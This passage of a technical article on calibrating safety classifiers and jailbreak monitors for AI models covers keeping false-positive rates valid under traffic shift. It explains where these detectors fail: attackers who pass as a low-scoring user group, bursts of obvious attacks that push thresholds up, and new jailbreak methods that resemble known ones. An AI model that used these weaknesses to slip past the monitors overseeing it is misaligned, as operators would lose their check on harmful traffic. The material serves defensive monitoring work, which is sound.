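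A rare group that becomes more common causes a different problem. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a group that grows from 0.05% of the data to about 1%, which gives its members a weight of about 21. With 100,000 calibration examples, the effective sample size is still about 83,000. But a new message's p-value includes the message's own weight, so for this group it can never be below about 21 in 100,000. At a target false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would need about 210,000 calibration examples before it could flag any message from the group. Until then, it would miss harmful messages from the group and from attackers who wrote like its members.

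The operator also has to know the weights. If only the shares of known groups have changed, the operator can calculate the weights by counting the messages in each group. Otherwise, Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones and use its odds as the weight. This worked well on their wing data, which had only five features, but with one type of classifier, about 2% of the estimated probabilities were exactly 1. That implies an infinite weight, so they had to cap the probabilities. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimated weights can even give a lower variance than the true ones in large samples.

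Small errors in the weights matter much more at low target rates. Pournaderi cites a bound by Lei and Candès under which estimated weights add at most half their average absolute error to the FPR. An average error of 0.01 could add 0.5 percentage points, which is 500 times a target of 1 in 100,000. Because the new messages also include some attacks, the classifier will give extra weight to harmless messages that resemble those attacks, which raises the threshold where the operator needs it low.

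Pournaderi mainly studies the calibration-conditional guarantee. An earlier method, by Park and colleagues, keeps each old example with probability w/B, where w is the example's weight and B is the largest weight. The kept examples are distributed like new traffic, so the exact binomial bound applies, but only n/B examples remain on average. Pournaderi instead keeps all the weighted examples and aims for a somewhat stricter rate than α. Its effective sample size is n divided by the average weight among the fraction α of new traffic with the highest weights.

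In the rare-group example with α = 5%, that average is 5.2, far below B = 21. For any target α below 1%, the highest-weighted share α lies entirely within the rare group, so the average is 21 and the advantage disappears. The table gives the minimum number of examples for δ = 5%.

| Target α | Fresh examples | Old examples, Park and colleagues' method | Old examples, Pournaderi's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
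| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 63,000 | about 126,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 630,000 | about 1.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 6.3 million | about 13 million |

Pournaderi's bound needs twice as many examples as random selection because it uses a general inequality instead of the exact binomial distribution. Weighting is therefore worthwhile mainly for an operator with a huge old calibration set and very little new traffic.

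### Giving recent examples more weight

If traffic drifts gradually, the operator can fix the weights in advance without estimating anything. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* suggests multiplying an example's weight by a constant ρ < 1 each time a newer one arrives. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes out the guarantee, which for a detector becomes

FPR ≤ α + Σ w̃ᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σw).

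Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new message, Zⁱ is the same sequence with the i-th example and the new message swapped, and d is the total variation distance between their distributions. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so the extra term is zero. Under drift, giving old examples low weights keeps the extra term small.

This bound holds for any kind of shift, but its extra term is added to the target and can be much larger than a very low target, as in the simpler bound in the previous section. The choice of ρ also limits how low the target can be. The total weight of all examples stays below ρ/(1 − ρ), so no p-value can be lower than 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.99, a detector with a target below 1% would flag nothing. A target of 1 in 100,000 requires ρ of at least 0.99999, and at that value an example takes about 69,000 messages to lose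 half its weight. That takes about ten minutes for the service with 10 million messages a day, but more than two months for a service with 1,000.

### Separate thresholds or the strictest one

An operator who can tell which group each message belongs to can set a separate threshold for each group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls this Mondrian conformal prediction. The FPR is then at most α within every group, so the overall FPR also stays at or below α however the groups' shares change. This holds only if the score distribution within each group stays the same, and each group needs the minimum number of calibration examples on its own.

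An operator who cannot identify the group can instead calibrate a threshold for each known source of harmless traffic and use the highest. The detector then flags a message only if its score exceeds every source's threshold, including that of its own source, so the conformal guarantee holds for each of these sources and any mixture of them. For the Neyman–Pearson guarantee to hold for all K sources at once, the operator calibrates each threshold at δ/K.

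The table compares these options for the pharmacists, assuming a target false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and unlimited calibration data. Harmful messages have a mean score of 4, regardless of who sends them.

| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate, pharmacists' messages | Detection rate, other messages | Valid if the pharmacists' share grows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for the current mix | 4.42 | 34% | 34% | No |
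| Separate thresholds | 5.79 and 3.72 | 4% | 61% | Yes |
| Highest threshold for everyone | 5.79 | 4% | 4% | Yes |

Separate thresholds for each group work best for most users, but an attacker who can pass as a pharmacist will almost always evade detection. Group membership should therefore depend on something hard to fake, such as a verified business account. Using the highest group threshold for everyone protects against any change in the mix of groups, but one high-scoring group can raise that threshold enough to make the detector nearly useless.

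Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, tested separate thresholds for texts of different lengths on detectors of machine-written text, where a false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags. Longer texts tended to score higher, so a single threshold high enough for long human-written texts missed many short machine-written ones. The researchers sorted 5,000 human-written calibration texts into length intervals of equal width and calculated a conformal threshold for each interval. They used a test set of 2,500 human-written and 2,500 machine-written texts. The table shows detection rates for two detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

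| Detector and data set | Target 1%, one threshold | Target 1%, by length | Target 0.5%, one threshold | Target 0.5%, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, MAGE | 50.2% | 75.8% | 24.1% | 73.3% |
| Binoculars, RealDet | 80.8% | 86.3% | 73.6% | 84.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, RealDet | 64.5% | 73.2% | 51.7% | 69.3% |

The gain was larger at the stricter target in all three cases. Zhu and colleagues report that FPRs stayed within every target from 20% down to 0.5%, although the 0.5% target allows only about 12 false positives in the test. At that target, the conformal method requires at least 199 texts in each interval, so 5,000 texts could fill 25 intervals. The same texts could fill five intervals at a target of 1 in 1,000, but could not fill one at 1 in 10,000.

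Grouping texts by length did not protect against a change of subject. When Zhu and colleagues calibrated on only one type of text (news articles, academic abstracts or social-media posts) and tested on other data, FPRs were higher than with more varied calibration sets.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use the other approach, which rejects every known source before raising an alarm. Their known sources are jailbreak methods instead of kinds of harmless traffic, and an alarm means that a stream of attack prompts comes from a method the operator has not seen before. The monitor, Persist-3, works in four steps:

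1. Calculate a conformal p-value for each prompt against each known method, based on the protected model's internal activations.
2. For each method, average −log p over the last ten prompts. A high average means that the method explains the recent prompts badly.
3. Take the lowest average, which belongs to the method that explains them best.
4. Raise an alarm if this lowest average stays at or above a threshold for three steps in a row.

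A stream from one known method usually fits none of the others, so raising an alarm as soon as one method fails to fit would not work.

Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 prompts, and in some streams the attacker switched methods halfway. They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

| Monitor | Alarms on streams from one known method | Alarms after a switch between known methods | Unknown methods detected |
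|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% | 45.8% |
| SR-DKW | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% | 64.8% |

No alarms in 1,835 streams would support a false-alarm rate of at most 0.16% per stream with 95% confidence if the streams were independent, but many of them share attack methods and calibration data. Qian and colleagues also point out that choosing the threshold on validation streams does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. The method's caution is a drawback here too, because attacks that resembled even one known attack method were hard to detect. The correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known attack method was 0.98.

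### Neyman–Pearson transfer

When attacks and harmless traffic have both changed, the operator may need a new classifier as well as a new threshold. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, train one on many labelled examples from an old setting, the source, and a few from the new one, the target. They do not assume that the two are similar. Their procedure narrows down a family of possible classifiers:

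1. Using the target data, keep the classifiers with an FPR of at most α plus a margin and a miss rate close to the best achievable.
2. Find the lowest FPR limit, no stricter than α, that at least one of these classifiers meets on the source's harmless examples. Discard those that exceed it, allowing for sampling error. This removes some classifiers that looked safe only because the target sample was small.
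3. Among the rest, look for a classifier whose miss rate is close to the best on both the source's harmful examples and the target's. If there is none, ignore the source's harmful examples and choose the one that misses the fewest target examples.

The chosen classifier always comes from the set that passed the first step, so irrelevant source data can worsen the guarantee by at most a constant factor compared with using target data alone.

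Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of harmless and harmful target examples. With high probability, the FPR is at most α plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n₀, and the miss rate exceeds the best possible by a term that shrinks like 1/√n₁. Both can be smaller if the source is informative. (Strictly, the bounds apply to smooth substitutes for the two error rates, and the true FPR is never higher than its substitute.)

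These rates are too slow for a safety classifier. The theorem requires the margin in the first step to be at most 7α/16, and even then it allows an FPR of nearly 1.9α. The required number of harmless target examples therefore grows like 1/α². For 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 212/α² examples, even without the term for the complexity of the classifier family. This is about 21,000 examples when α is 10%, 212 million when it is 1 in 1,000, and 2 trillion when it is 1 in 100,000.

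In practice the procedure worked with far fewer examples, but only at a high FPR limit. Kalan and colleagues set α = 10% and used it to detect heavy rain at a target location, with data from another location and 40 target examples per class. When the source data was informative, the FPR stayed close to 10%, while training on target data alone exceeded the limit by more and missed more heavy rain. When the source data was uninformative, the two methods did about equally well. For an FPR limit of 1 in 10,000, an operator could use transfer learning to train a better score and then set the threshold on fresh harmless messages with the umbrella algorithm.

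### Adjusting the threshold after every message

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method uses a working level α(t), which starts at or near the target α, and flags a message if its conformal p-value is at most α(t). After each harmless message, the update is

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × [α − err(t)],

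where err(t) is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A false alarm lowers the working level, which raises the threshold, and every harmless message that passes raises the level slightly. After T harmless messages,

|share of false alarms − α| ≤ [max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ] / (γT).

This holds for any sequence of messages. If the working level falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and no false alarms can occur until the level recovers. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. It equals its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − err(t), so that sum is bounded too.

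Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a target error rate of 10% and γ = 0.005. Over two-year windows, the error rate stayed within normal random variation of the target, even during the 2008 financial crisis. When the level was fixed at 10%, the error rate was sometimes far from the target.

With the same step size and a target of 1 in 100,000, the bound reaches the target only after about 20 million harmless messages. A more serious problem is that one false alarm lowers the working level by 0.005, or 500 times the target. Offsetting that takes about 100,000 clean messages, so the first false alarm switches the detector off for about that many messages. Even if traffic never changed and the p-values were exact, the detector would be off for about 94% of messages in the long run and have an FPR of about 18 in 100,000 during the rest. The average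 FPR would be exactly on target, but nearly all attacks would get through. At a target of 1 in 1,000, the first false alarm would still switch the detector off for about 800 messages.

A smaller step avoids this, but the guarantee then takes extremely long to become useful. With γ = 1 in a million, each false alarm lowers the level by only a tenth of the target, but the bound would take 100 billion messages to reach 1 in 100,000, or 27 years at 10 million a day. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later method that adapts to the size of the shift and gives bounds for shorter periods. These bounds limit the squared distance between the working level and the ideal one, so an error of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a squared distance of 1 in 10 billion.

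The update also requires knowing whether each message was harmless, and reviewers mostly see flagged ones. This matters less for counting false alarms, since the operator can treat unflagged messages as harmless when only 1 in 100,000 is harmful. But reviews take time, and if they take a day, a busy service handles 10 million messages before the threshold changes in response. If the operator instead counts every flag as a false alarm, attackers can raise the threshold by sending a burst of obviously harmful messages.

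### Monitoring and recalibration

A simpler approach is to keep the threshold fixed, count confirmed false alarms and recalibrate when there are too many. Among a million harmless messages, a detector with an FPR of 1 in 100,000 raises 10 false alarms on average, or 20 if its FPR has doubled. If the operator recalibrates at 17 or more, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, there is a 78% chance of detecting the doubling and a 2.7% chance of recalibrating when the FPR hasn't changed.

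A service with 10 million messages a day could run this test ten times a day, but it would get a false alarm about every four days. Counting over a whole day works better. The expected count is then 100 normally and 200 if the rate doubles. A limit of 140 would almost always catch a doubling, and the count would exceed it by chance on only about 1 day in 10,000. A service with 1,000 messages a day needs almost three years to collect a million, so it cannot monitor a rate this low directly.

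These figures assume that false alarms are independent. But one nurse who repeats a falsely flagged question could reach the limit alone, so the operator should count affected users as well as messages.

A small service can instead monitor a lower threshold, such as one that 1 in 100 harmless messages exceeds. This would reveal a rise in everyone's scores, but it could miss the arrival of a group like the pharmacists, who change the rate much less at that threshold than in the far tail. A stable rate at the lower threshold is therefore weak evidence that the tail has not changed.

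When monitoring shows a problem, the operator can use the higher of the old threshold and a provisional new one while collecting more data. If traffic differs between day and night or weekdays and weekends, the final calibration set should cover at least a full week. A set collected in the first busy hour would meet the minimum size but might not represent the rest of the week.

A change to the detector or the protected model requires new calibration scores even if the traffic has not changed. A new model version changes the activations that a probe reads, and a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can change them too. Rewording a prompted classifier's instructions can change its scores. The old order statistics then no longer describe the detector's scores, and even small changes matter. If scores for harmless inputs are normally distributed and rise by a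 tenth of a standard deviation, the FPR increases by about 30% at a target of 1 in 100 and by about 55% at 1 in 100,000.

In this case the operator only needs to rescore the old messages, provided they still represent live traffic. If the classifier also reads the model's responses, the new model must first generate new responses to them. A shadow deployment of the new version tests the changes in the model and the traffic together.

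Each recalibration is another chance to set a threshold whose true false-positive rate exceeds the target, so the union bound applies to successive versions as it does to competing detectors. To keep the overall δ at 5% over ten versions, the operator calibrates each at 0.5%. For a target false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, this raises the minimum calibration sample from about 300,000 harmless messages to about 530,000.
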